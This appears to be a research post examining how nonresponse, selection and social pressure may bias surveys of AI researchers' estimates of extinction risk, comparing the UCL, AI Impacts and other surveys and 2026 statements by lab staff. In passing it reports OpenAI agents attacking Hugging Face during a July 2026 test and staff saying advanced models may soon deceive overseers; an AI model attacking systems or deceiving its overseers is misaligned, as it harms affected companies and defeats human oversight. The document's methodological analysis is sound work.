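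One explanation is that people may be less troubled by a danger that is distant or beyond their control than by one in today's news, even if multiplying probability by harm would rank the first one higher. Another is that some researchers who write 10% in a survey don't believe it firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about. The UCL survey cannot separate these explanations because it did not collect probability estimates. Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. The 3% result is good evidence for that claim and counts against the idea that the field is preoccupied with extinction, but it is only weak evidence that researchers think extinction very unlikely.

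### Grace's criticism

Grace criticised the UCL survey in the same FAQ, published in October 2025. She said it was 53% larger than her 2023 survey but worse in most relevant ways. She said its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and that its organisers had not selected the population transparently. She added that they appeared to have made no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and to have excluded 20% of completed surveys.

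Grace's comparison of response rates mixes two definitions. The 4% for UCL includes only the questionnaires that the team analysed, while the AI Impacts rate includes anyone who answered at least one question and leaves out email addresses that failed. Comparing only people who finished is fairer, and gives about 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. If the 99,516 UCL invitations included failed addresses at the 8% rate that AI Impacts found, the UCL figure would rise to 5.8%. Grace is right that her survey had the higher response rate, but it was about two and a half times UCL's rather than nearly four times.

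The UCL survey also had a higher dropout rate. About 30% of those who started it did not finish, compared with 5% of those who answered at least one question in the AI Impacts survey. Some of that difference may again come from definitions. If "started" includes people who opened the UCL survey but answered nothing, the comparable AI Impacts figure is about 19% of everyone who opened the survey. Either way, people who quit because they disliked the questions affected the UCL result more than the AI Impacts result.

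Grace's criticism about nonresponse bias is valid. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge self-selection but do not estimate its size or direction. They could at least have compared respondents' publication records with those of nonrespondents, as the AI Impacts team did.

Her complaint about the population is weaker now that the 2026 paper describes it. The team drew names at random from a defined set of articles, so it did not pick individuals for their opinions. It chose the set, but Grace's team also chose its six conferences and journals. In Scientific American, Margaret Mitchell criticised the absence of AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have put other risks first.

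The paper has not fully corrected its faulty reporting of the excluded questionnaires. As the arithmetic above shows, they would have to be extremely different from the rest to change the main finding.

### Which way selection would push

The UCL survey had a more social focus than the AI Impacts one. Its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), came from the Public Voices in AI project. The team wanted to learn about researchers' values and their views on the role of the public. An invitation that mentioned these aims could have attracted people who care about bias, jobs or the ownership of data. They would probably name such harms as their first worry, which would make the 3% too low.

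Selection could also have worked the other way. Researchers who fear extinction often want governments and the public to have more say over AI, so a survey about values might appeal to them too. The survey offered no payment, so interest in the subject probably affected who responded more than it did in the AI Impacts survey, but that alone does not show which group was more likely to respond.

O'Donovan and colleagues do not quote the survey invitation in their paper, so the evidence about who chose to respond comes from the respondents' other answers. Most respondents do not appear to be critics of AI. Tech Brew reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the reverse. The respondents also do not seem especially interested in the social study of AI, since the first report found that researchers do not pay attention to social science research. Without nonrespondents'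 answers to the same questions, however, nobody can tell whether the wider field is even more optimistic.

About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, at 5% compared with 1%. Even if every researcher thought AGI inevitable and answered as they did, the 3% figure would rise only to about 5%. Karanam reports that the 3% was consistent between academia and industry.

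The formula for the relative response rate shows how strong any remaining selection would have to be. Here k compares researchers who would name existential risk with everyone else. If they were half as likely to answer (k = 0.5), the true share would be

0.034 / (0.034 + 0.5 × 0.966) ≈ 6.6%

If researchers who put existential risk first were a third as likely to answer the survey as the others, their true share would be about 9.5%. For that share to reach half the field, they would have to be 28 times less likely to answer. It would therefore take much more response bias to overturn this finding than the AI Impacts finding that most researchers give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That majority would disappear if the researchers who give such a chance were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others.

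The team could still test the effect of the invitation, because its list contains about 65,700 authors it never invited. It could write to two random groups of them, describing the survey to one as a study of AI and society and to the other as a study of the future of AI, and then compare their first worries. Any difference larger than chance would show that the description affects who replies or how they answer.

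### One standard for both surveys

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | All reachable authors from six venues | Random sample of preprint authors |
| Finished, as a share of those invited | About 14% | 5.3% |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Nonrespondents' public records | Compared with respondents' | No comparison reported |
| Nonrespondents' opinions | Unknown | Unknown |

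In the AI Impacts survey, 85% of the people invited did not answer, and more than 92% of those invited to the University College London survey never started it. Neither survey measured the opinions of its nonrespondents, so nonresponse is a reason to doubt both results, and at least as strong a reason to doubt the 3% as the AI Impacts results.

Objections similar to those about AI Impacts' funders and organisers could be made about the UCL survey. Public programmes on responsible AI funded it, its organisers say they began with an interest in democratising AI research, and one of its funders published the summary that called the result a corrective. For both surveys, these connections are a reason to check the wording of the questions and headlines, but they don't show that the answers are wrong.

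Both surveys also limit what respondents can express. Respondents must assume HLMI to answer some AI Impacts questions, as Dietterich objected, and to answer the UCL question they must be worried about something and put only one worry first. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities of catastrophe hides the diversity of researchers' opinions. An open question reveals more of that diversity, but not how seriously respondents take the risks they don't mention.

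Unlike the other survey, the UCL survey has unexplained exclusions and no comparison with nonrespondents, so its sample is less reliable as a picture of its population. Its main finding is still less vulnerable to nonresponse than the other survey's, because 3% is so far from a majority. A sceptic can reasonably use it to argue that few researchers put extinction first, but would need a question about the probability of extinction to argue that few think it could happen.

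## The 2024 AI Impacts survey: fewer replies and a higher median

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, a few months after the UCL team collected its answers, and published the results in September 2026. A smaller share of researchers replied than in any earlier round, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was higher.

According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same final number. Its summary wrongly calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, since the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and the UCL team analysed 4,260 questionnaires.

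The general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question has produced these results since AI Impacts introduced it:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Portfolio also combines the answers to the three versions of the question. Across all 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports the same number of answers, with a mean of 18% and a median of 10%.

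The fall in the response rate may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the 15% for 2023 excludes addresses that did not work. If the 10% for 2024 counts every address the team wrote to, the comparable figure for 2023 is about 14%.

A teaser on Portfolio's site says that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. The teaser omits "of respondents", as Tegmark's version of the 2022 result did, but the article itself explains the response rate and warns that the sample does not represent the whole industry.

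### Why the median doubled

The median rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median exaggerates the change because, as in 2022, it was already close to the point where answers jump from 5% to 10%, both popular round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general version gave at least 10%, so a rise of three percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

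Pooling the three 2023 versions gives a better measure of the change. About 46.5% of the pooled answers were at or above 10%, compared with 51% in 2024. Chance alone would rarely produce a 4.5-point difference in samples of this size, but the change is still modest, and a headline about doubled risk would misdescribe it.

The new median is also sensitive to missing answers. About 760 of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%. Another 91 people in the analysed sample did not answer any version of the question. If all 91 had given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would have been 48% and the median would have been below 10%. The median would have stayed at 10% or more if about a third of them had given at least 10%.

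Some critics suspect that answering in round numbers inflates the estimates, because a person who thinks the risk is one in a million may still write 5%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that supports this suspicion. The researchers gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers in the usual format.

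Grace doubts that rounding up explains her results. She argues that someone who believes in a tiny risk and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny fractions. She adds that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas more thought should lower answers that come from confusion. Her first argument is the strongest. The last is less certain because people who already fear advanced AI may read more about it. Rounding up would also have affected the 2023 survey, so it cannot explain the rise from 2023 to 2024.

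### Selection, filtering or a change of opinion

Changes in wording are unlikely to explain the difference, because Grace says the questions have stayed almost identical from year to year. Both surveys also recruited researchers who had published at the same venues, although a year apart.

Removing people invited by mistake could have contributed to the rise. The team dropped 472 responses, or 23% of those it received. Grace had criticised the UCL survey for excluding 20% of its completed questionnaires, so this removal deserves the same scrutiny, though in this case the team gave a reason. Suppose the 2023 sample contained the same proportion of wrongly invited people and nobody removed them. For the filter to explain the whole rise, only about 31% of the wrongly invited people could have given at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of the genuine authors. That is a large difference, but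 it is possible if most of the wrongly invited people worked in other fields.

The filter also makes the response rate less certain. If wrongly invited people replied as often as authors did, about 10% of authors replied. If nearly all the wrongly invited people replied, perhaps to point out the mistake, only about 8% of authors did.

Stronger self-selection is harder to rule out. By the formula for the relative response rate k, it could explain the 2024 result if worried researchers became only about 1.2 times as likely to reply, relative to others, as they were in 2023. For example, if opinions had not changed and the 2023 result was unbiased, response rates of 11.2% among people who would give at least 10% and 9.4% among everyone else would produce the 2024 result.

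A small number of very worried people could have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the general question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey. The study attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but also lists changes to the question and its answer format, the different population, and more than two years of AI progress. If about one in sixteen of the 2024 respondents had resembled that audience and the rest the 2023 respondents, the mean would have risen to 18.3% and the share giving at least 10% to about 50%.

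More recipients may also have recognised the survey by 2024. Grace reports that four respondents mentioned her first name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. The survey included no question about this, so the number of recipients who recognised her is unknown.

The response rate was lower in 2023 than in 2016, but the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was the same, so fewer replies do not always come with higher estimates. The people who stopped replying may have been busy, tired of surveys, or unwilling to repeat one they had taken the year before.

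The results could also reflect a real change of opinion. Respondents in 2024 gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 forecast, and people who expect HLMI sooner may think there is less time to make it safe. But earlier dates do not reliably bring higher estimates of risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved much further, from 2059 to 2047 by Portfolio's figures, while the mean on the general question rose by only half a point.

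Respondents were divided on the pace of AI development, which does not suggest a sample full of alarmed people. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%, which could reflect a change in opinion or a change in who replied.

Respondents who give a high probability of catastrophe are also not always very alarmed by it. Only 43% thought that AI causing a catastrophe within the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, although 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. The question about extinction or disempowerment had no time limit in two of its three versions, so some people may have been thinking of a danger many decades away. By contrast, 83% thought that AI making false information easier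 to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Given these figures, chance and new wording are poor explanations for the pooled rise, but it could still reflect either self-selection or a change of opinion, since both would raise the same numbers. A better test would compare the answers of people who took part in both rounds. Many authors publish at these venues year after year, so the team must have invited many of them twice. If those who replied both times gave higher answers in 2024, some researchers had changed their minds. If their answers stayed the same while the overall share rose, a change in the mix of respondents would be the more likely explanation.

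Whatever caused the rise, the survey measured opinion in December 2024, so it cannot show how researchers reacted when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. SMARTmania says that incident intensified the debate about AI risk.

### What people who declined said

The 2024 team added a link that let recipients quickly say why they did not want to take part. Only 12 of the almost 18,000 people who did not take the survey used it.

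Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace lists these as advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Dreyfus thought the questions rested on a mistake, whereas these two were concerned about how other people would use the answers.

Such refusals probably push the result upwards, since people who oppose a slowdown or prefer to discuss present problems seem likely to give lower estimates of extinction risk. But a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still believe that a slowdown would make matters worse, perhaps by giving a less careful developer the lead. If the two people did hold low estimates, refusing was counterproductive, because it kept two low answers out of a survey whose influence they feared.

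Two out of 12 is about 17%, well above the roughly 10% that Grace took from this poll. The difference matters because sceptics could have overturned the 2023 majority if they made up 16% of nonrespondents. But 12 answers are too few to show which figure is right. Even if they were a random sample of nonrespondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

They were almost certainly not a random sample, because each person had to open the email, decide against the survey and care enough to explain why. People with strong objections were probably overrepresented relative to people who deleted the message unread, in which case 17% is too high. But others may have objected too strongly to want to help the organisers.

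Grace also warns that an answer such as "don't have time" can hide an opinion, because the person might have made time if they had been more concerned. For a task of about 15 minutes, lack of time usually means that the person would rather do something else.

This could bias a survey even if everyone who didn't reply could honestly say they had no time. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 equally busy researchers, 400 are worried about AI and 600 are not. Of the worried group, 15% make time for the survey because the subject seems important, while 10% of the others reply out of curiosity or for the payment. The organisers receive 60 replies from each group and report that half the field is worried, although the true share is 40%.

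Reasons for declining therefore help identify open objections, but they cannot measure nonresponse bias. The organisers could learn more by using the link to ask people for their probability of extinction instead of a reason.

### Researchers who never received an invitation

According to Portfolio, the survey team also cautions that researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers have published less and less at the venues from which the team draws its list. Survey researchers call this coverage error, meaning that the invitation list omits some of the population of interest. The gap arises before anyone decides whether to reply.

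Even if all 19,874 recipients had answered, the survey would still have missed every company researcher who had not published at one of the six venues in 2023. Giving more weight to the frontier-company staff who did take part would only partly correct for this omission, because those who publish may differ from colleagues whose work stays inside the company.

Coverage error can also combine with nonresponse. In the 2023 survey, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. If frontier-company staff are half as likely as other researchers to be on the list and about 60% as likely to reply once invited, their share of respondents will be about 30% of what it should be.

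Some evidence suggests that these missing researchers think differently about the future of AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)* is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Academics were more sceptical than frontier-company staff about explosive growth, in which AI systems speed up their own development. If the same difference exists in the wider field, a survey with too few company researchers could understate how many expect very rapid progress.

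Such a survey does not necessarily understate concern about extinction, because a person can expect explosive growth and be confident that it will go well. In the same interviews, 20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so many of them evidently connected rapid progress with danger. But the interviewers chose a small group of leading researchers, whose concern may not match that of ordinary employees. Public warnings by individual company staff may also be unrepresentative, because staff choose for themselves whether to speak.

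The missing staff may also know things that other researchers do not. Of the 25 participants, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If that happens, academics will have to judge the risk without having used the most capable systems. The absence of company researchers would then matter more, even if they remained a small part of the field.

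How much the gap matters depends on whose opinion the survey is meant to describe. If frontier-company staff made up 3% of all AI researchers and the 2024 survey had missed every one of them, including them would raise the share giving at least a 10% chance from 51% to at most 52.5%. The survey could therefore describe the whole field reasonably well without them, but it would be a poor guide to what the people building the most capable systems believe, because their views could be completely different and barely change the total.

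Choosing participants for their expertise can still leave few from frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to rank risks. Nine of them worked at frontier AI companies, or 4.0% of those whose employer was known, while university staff made up 44.9%. In a group of nine, one person changing their answer would move the group's result by 11 percentage points.

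### A panel of chosen experts

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits prominent experts, including staff at frontier companies, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and asks them for forecasts repeatedly. The panel can include people who do not publish at academic conferences. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute also puts its questions to experienced forecasters and members of the public, and later checks how accurate the predictions were.

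In late spring 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg called the institute's polls the best attempt it knew of to forecast the future of AI, and wrote that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the chances are still disturbingly high.

This question is clearer than the AI Impacts one in some respects, because it specifies a number of deaths instead of asking about "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The two questions also cover different events. An engineered disease that killed a billion people would count under the institute's question even if humanity recovered completely, but probably not under the AI Impacts one. A future in which AI systems permanently took control without killing anyone would count only under the AI Impacts question. Human extinction would count under both. A different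 figure from the panel would therefore not by itself show that nonresponse had distorted the AI Impacts result.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks for forecasts under stated conditions. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Leaving out the condition misstates the result, as it does with the AI Impacts question that assumes HLMI.

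The same report describes some of the reasoning behind the forecasts. People who expected governments to restrict AI models early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new enforcement powers under European law. Those who expected later restrictions argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action. Explanations like these can show when people's forecasts differ because they interpret events differently, which percentages alone cannot show.

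The panel includes company staff, but its overall median mostly reflects whichever groups are largest, so it does not measure the staff's views. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies do. Readers could learn what company staff think only if the institute reported their answers separately and the group were large enough.

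Recruiting such a panel also introduces selection effects. The organizers must decide who counts as prominent, and a different list could include more safety specialists, economists or critics of AI risk. Those invited must also agree to repeated surveys, which probably appeals most to people who already enjoy thinking about the future of AI. A researcher who considers such forecasts worthless is unlikely to join, just as Dreyfus refused a much shorter questionnaire.

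A high response rate among panel members can hide how many people declined to join the panel. If 30% of the experts approached agree to join, and 80% of those members answer a particular round, only 24% of the experts approached have answered it. The rate among everyone approached is the one to compare with the 10% in the AI Impacts survey. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the panel's organisers chose whom to approach in a way that AI Impacts did not.

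Worried experts can also leave a panel at a different rate from the others. In a hypothetical panel of 400 experts, 160 (40%) are worried. If 3% of the worried members and 6% of the others drop out between each round and the next, about 125 worried members and 146 others remain after eight intervals. The worried share has risen from 40% to 46%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Panel organisers can detect this problem more easily than a team that surveys new people each time, because a panel has earlier answers from members who leave. The organisers can check whether those members were less worried than the ones who stayed, and measure changes of opinion using only people who answered every round. Neither method covers experts who refused to join. Repeated questioning may also change the members, who might read more about a risk because they expect to be asked about it again.

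## Social desirability: anonymous answers and named statements

A panel that recruits and keeps the right experts will still produce misleading results if its members report numbers they do not believe. Comparing respondents with nonrespondents cannot detect this social desirability bias.

### Pressures to answer low or high

Concern for their reputation probably leads researchers to give lower risk estimates than they believe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has argued that a researcher who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it likely risks sounding like a prophet of doom. He also suggested that pessimists may keep quiet to avoid being accused of starting a panic or having to defend an unusual view at length. Employees of AI companies may also worry that a high estimate will embarrass their employer or invite regulation.

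Other pressures lead respondents to give higher estimates. A high number can seem responsible, especially to organisers who take extinction seriously, and it can make the respondent's own work sound important. AI safety researchers benefit if the danger looks large, and people who build AI may like to think it is powerful enough to end the world.

An anonymous online survey weakens any pressure from colleagues, employers or journalists, because none of them will see who gave which answer. It does less to reduce the wish to please the organisers, since respondents may still know who they are. Respondents can also answer strategically. A researcher who wants more money for safety work can write 40% while believing 5%, and one who opposes regulation can write zero, without having to defend the number. Anonymity therefore removes most of the pressure to play the risk down but only some of the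 pressure to play it up. Any remaining distortion of answers in the AI Impacts results is somewhat more likely to overstate concern than to understate it, although sceptics who answer strategically could cancel it out.

Respondents also have to believe that the survey is anonymous. Someone who clicked on a personal link, or gave contact details to collect $50, may wonder whether the organisers can connect their answers to their name.

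### Bensinger's 2021 survey

In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres passed the survey on to their colleagues. He received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%.

Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about this happening because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and the second because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Respondents disagreed widely. Among those who left comments, answers to the second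 question ranged from 2% to 96%.

These figures come from people who had chosen to work on AI risk, so they do not represent the field as a whole. But the survey started a discussion about whether people give lower estimates in public. One reader had been collecting earlier estimates, mostly from named individuals at the same organisations, and found that Bensinger's results ranked about fourth highest of roughly 15. This is consistent with named people lowering their estimates, since an anonymous survey of their colleagues should then produce higher ones.

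Another reader described feeling this pressure. In two conversations with people who might find high probabilities off-putting, they gave lower probabilities than usual for the arrival of transformative AI. In a 2020 survey, they felt uneasy about writing 65% where respected colleagues would probably write 10%, but gave the honest figure anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the idea that anonymity protects against understatement.

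The reader with the collection then reasonably objected that three earlier anonymised surveys, including the 2016 AI Impacts survey, had all produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. If anonymity explained his high figures, those surveys should have had high figures too. Public estimates could also be low because optimists are more willing than pessimists to publish a number, even if every estimate is honest.

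Bensinger's role in the survey may have raised respondents' risk estimates. He warned that some respondents knew he considered the risk high, and that people who had followed his recent argument about it on the forum might have taken their numbers from that discussion. He removed names before publishing the answers, so at least some respondents were anonymous to the public but not to him.

However, of the 19 respondents who were safety researchers at five of the organisations, only 11 (58%) put more than a 10% chance on a claim close to his first question. He had predicted that at least 80% would.

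A second, roughly comparable survey from the same year had 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations. It asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including misuse, which is a broader category than Bensinger's. The estimates should therefore have been higher, but they were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. One of the second survey's organisers thought this was partly because respondents knew who ran Bensinger's survey.

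The two surveys also differed in format and population. The second survey offered a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led respondents to think low answers were normal. Bensinger's survey let people type any number. Among respondents who named an employer, five of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the second.

The five respondents who identified themselves as MIRI staff gave much higher estimates than the other respondents, with a mean of 80% on the second question. Leaving them out lowers the survey's mean from about 40% to 35%. The mean was 28% among the 22 people who named another employer and 45% among the 17 who named none.

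That last figure could reflect social pressure, because people with alarming estimates may have preferred not to attach an employer's name to them. But some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. If the rest held the same views as the 22, five or six MIRI staff would be enough to produce the 45%. That would mean about 60% of the people invited from MIRI replied (10 or 11 of 17), compared with about a third of everyone else. The difference would then come from nonresponse bias rather than social pressure. The published answers fit both explanations, and with groups this small, chance could account for much of the difference.

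### What researchers think their colleagues believe

How freely people speak also depends on what they think their colleagues believe. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements, then asked them to guess what share of the field would agree.

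The team counted only people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 who qualified, 327 responded, or about 5%. The true response rate is unknown because the team relied mostly on public announcements, and nobody knows how many researchers saw one. About 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, which Michael and colleagues considered one of the most likely sources of bias.

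About 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". That share excludes people who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. They made up less than 20% of respondents on every question, so at least 29% of all respondents agreed with this statement.

Agreeing that something is plausible does not commit anyone to a specific probability, so the 36% cannot be compared with the share of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least 10%. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates how many are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is reasonable for negative effects in general, but people who reject the comparison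 with nuclear war should not be counted as believing that a catastrophe of that size is plausible.

The guesses about colleagues were often far from the truth:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
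| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

Respondents predicted their colleagues' views on AGI more accurately. About 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers, and guesses about colleagues' answers were divided in much the same way. Michael and colleagues do not discuss any misjudgement on the catastrophe statement, so their clearest evidence that researchers misread one another comes from other subjects.

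Researchers can keep quiet about their concerns because they underestimate how many colleagues share them. Suppose that 36 of 100 researchers think an AI catastrophe is plausible, but all 100 believe that only ten do. If each of the 36 would raise the subject at a conference only if they expected at least 25 people to agree, none of them will. Their silence then seems to confirm that hardly anyone is worried. An anonymous survey would reveal that 36 think a catastrophe is plausible, and publishing that result might make them willing to speak, even if nobody's view of the risk changed.

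The same mechanism can discourage sceptics from speaking. In the NLP survey, people who doubted that scaling would solve everything outnumbered believers by nearly five to one, yet the average respondent expected a roughly even split. A doubter with that impression might well have avoided the argument. The survey also found that 89% of respondents thought the field's effect on the world had been positive so far, over 15 points more than they had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion, which would make the field look more worried than it is.

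The forum user lilly's objection to the 2023 AI Impacts survey relied partly on a professor's impression of colleagues' concern, and these errors weaken that objection too. NLP researchers misjudged their colleagues' views by as much as 30 percentage points, and those who were completely confident in their guesses had a slightly larger average error than those who were only slightly confident. Such an impression is weak evidence against even a survey with a low response rate.

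### Statements by company staff in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

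Several people at AI companies soon agreed with Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for the problem, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026) collects further replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but he found the pace of development terrifying.

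Coxon's claim would be strong evidence of social desirability bias if anyone could check it. Checking it would require the same person's private and public estimates, and Coxon did not name the people he had heard. His claim is also about statements to the press. If he is right, newspaper interviews probably understate senior people's concern, but anonymous questionnaires could still be accurate.

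Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his share options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). People seldom give up money to support a belief they don't hold, so he is less likely to have exaggerated deliberately. But his leaving doesn't show whether the colleagues who stayed share his belief.

Accounts of people at the labs also conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reports meeting many people at Anthropic who expect to muddle through, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's impression of her peers. In November, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) reported that at least 24 sources had told the news site Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models. Some added that executives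 did not understand the size of the risk, whereas Coxon had described executives who understood the danger and hid their fear. Both accounts may be true of different executives, but neither shows how many fit each description.

The number of people who spoke out in September is also a poor measure of how concern had changed. thezvi calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they already held because others have done so first. In a group of ten equally worried colleagues, one might speak regardless, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten eventually speak if the first person does, and none do if that person is away, so journalists could report ten warnings or none although the group's beliefs are the same either way.

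Not everyone who resigns in protest fears extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and criticised the industry's carelessness, but thezvi describes him as not especially worried about existential risk. Assuming that everyone who resigns in protest assigns a high probability to extinction would therefore overstate concern.

### The Palisade interviews and the recruitment argument

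Later in September, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says participants described their fears as sincere and not marketing. They also said the companies celebrate staff who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, employees have a reason to keep their worries to themselves at work.

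Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Like Hubinger's figure, these estimates are at or above the 10% median among anonymous respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey. But hardly anyone who put the risk at 1% would volunteer for such a video, so the comparison does not show that people give higher numbers under their own names.

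According to Smartmania, Palisade acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety staff are overrepresented. Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and so far published 12, so the published set also depends on which interviews it chose to release. Only one of the 12 people in the published interviews had worked at Anthropic, and he had left.

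Other people suspect that talk of doom benefits AI companies. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade dismisses the arguments as science fiction and says the leading companies find them tempting because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". He works at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and belongs to OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he has some contact with the industry he criticises.

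Guerrero-Saade's explanation does not require anyone to lie. If companies attract people who find stories of superintelligence compelling, their staff will be sincerely worried and would give high estimates even in an anonymous survey. Because of who takes these jobs, the staff's estimates would be a poor guide to what other researchers think. However, Guerrero-Saade offers an opinion about motives, with no figures on whom the companies hire or why those people join. His remark and Coxon's are both testimony, so a reader who discounts one for lack of measurement should also discount the other.

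Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind telling viewers that they should distrust what she says because the company pays her. Her salary could give her a reason to understate the risk to protect the company from alarm, or to overstate it to make the company's product sound powerful, so it doesn't show which way to correct her testimony.

Private conversations avoid some of these pressures. Zershaaneh Qureshi introduces an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spoken off the record with many people in Silicon Valley. One man told Sun that superintelligent AI systems would deserve the future more than humans do. She does not think this view is common. Few people would want their name attached to it. A researcher who held it might expect AI to replace humanity and still honestly give a low answer to the AI Impacts question about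 an "extremely bad" outcome, because they would not consider that replacement extremely bad.

### Tests that would measure shading

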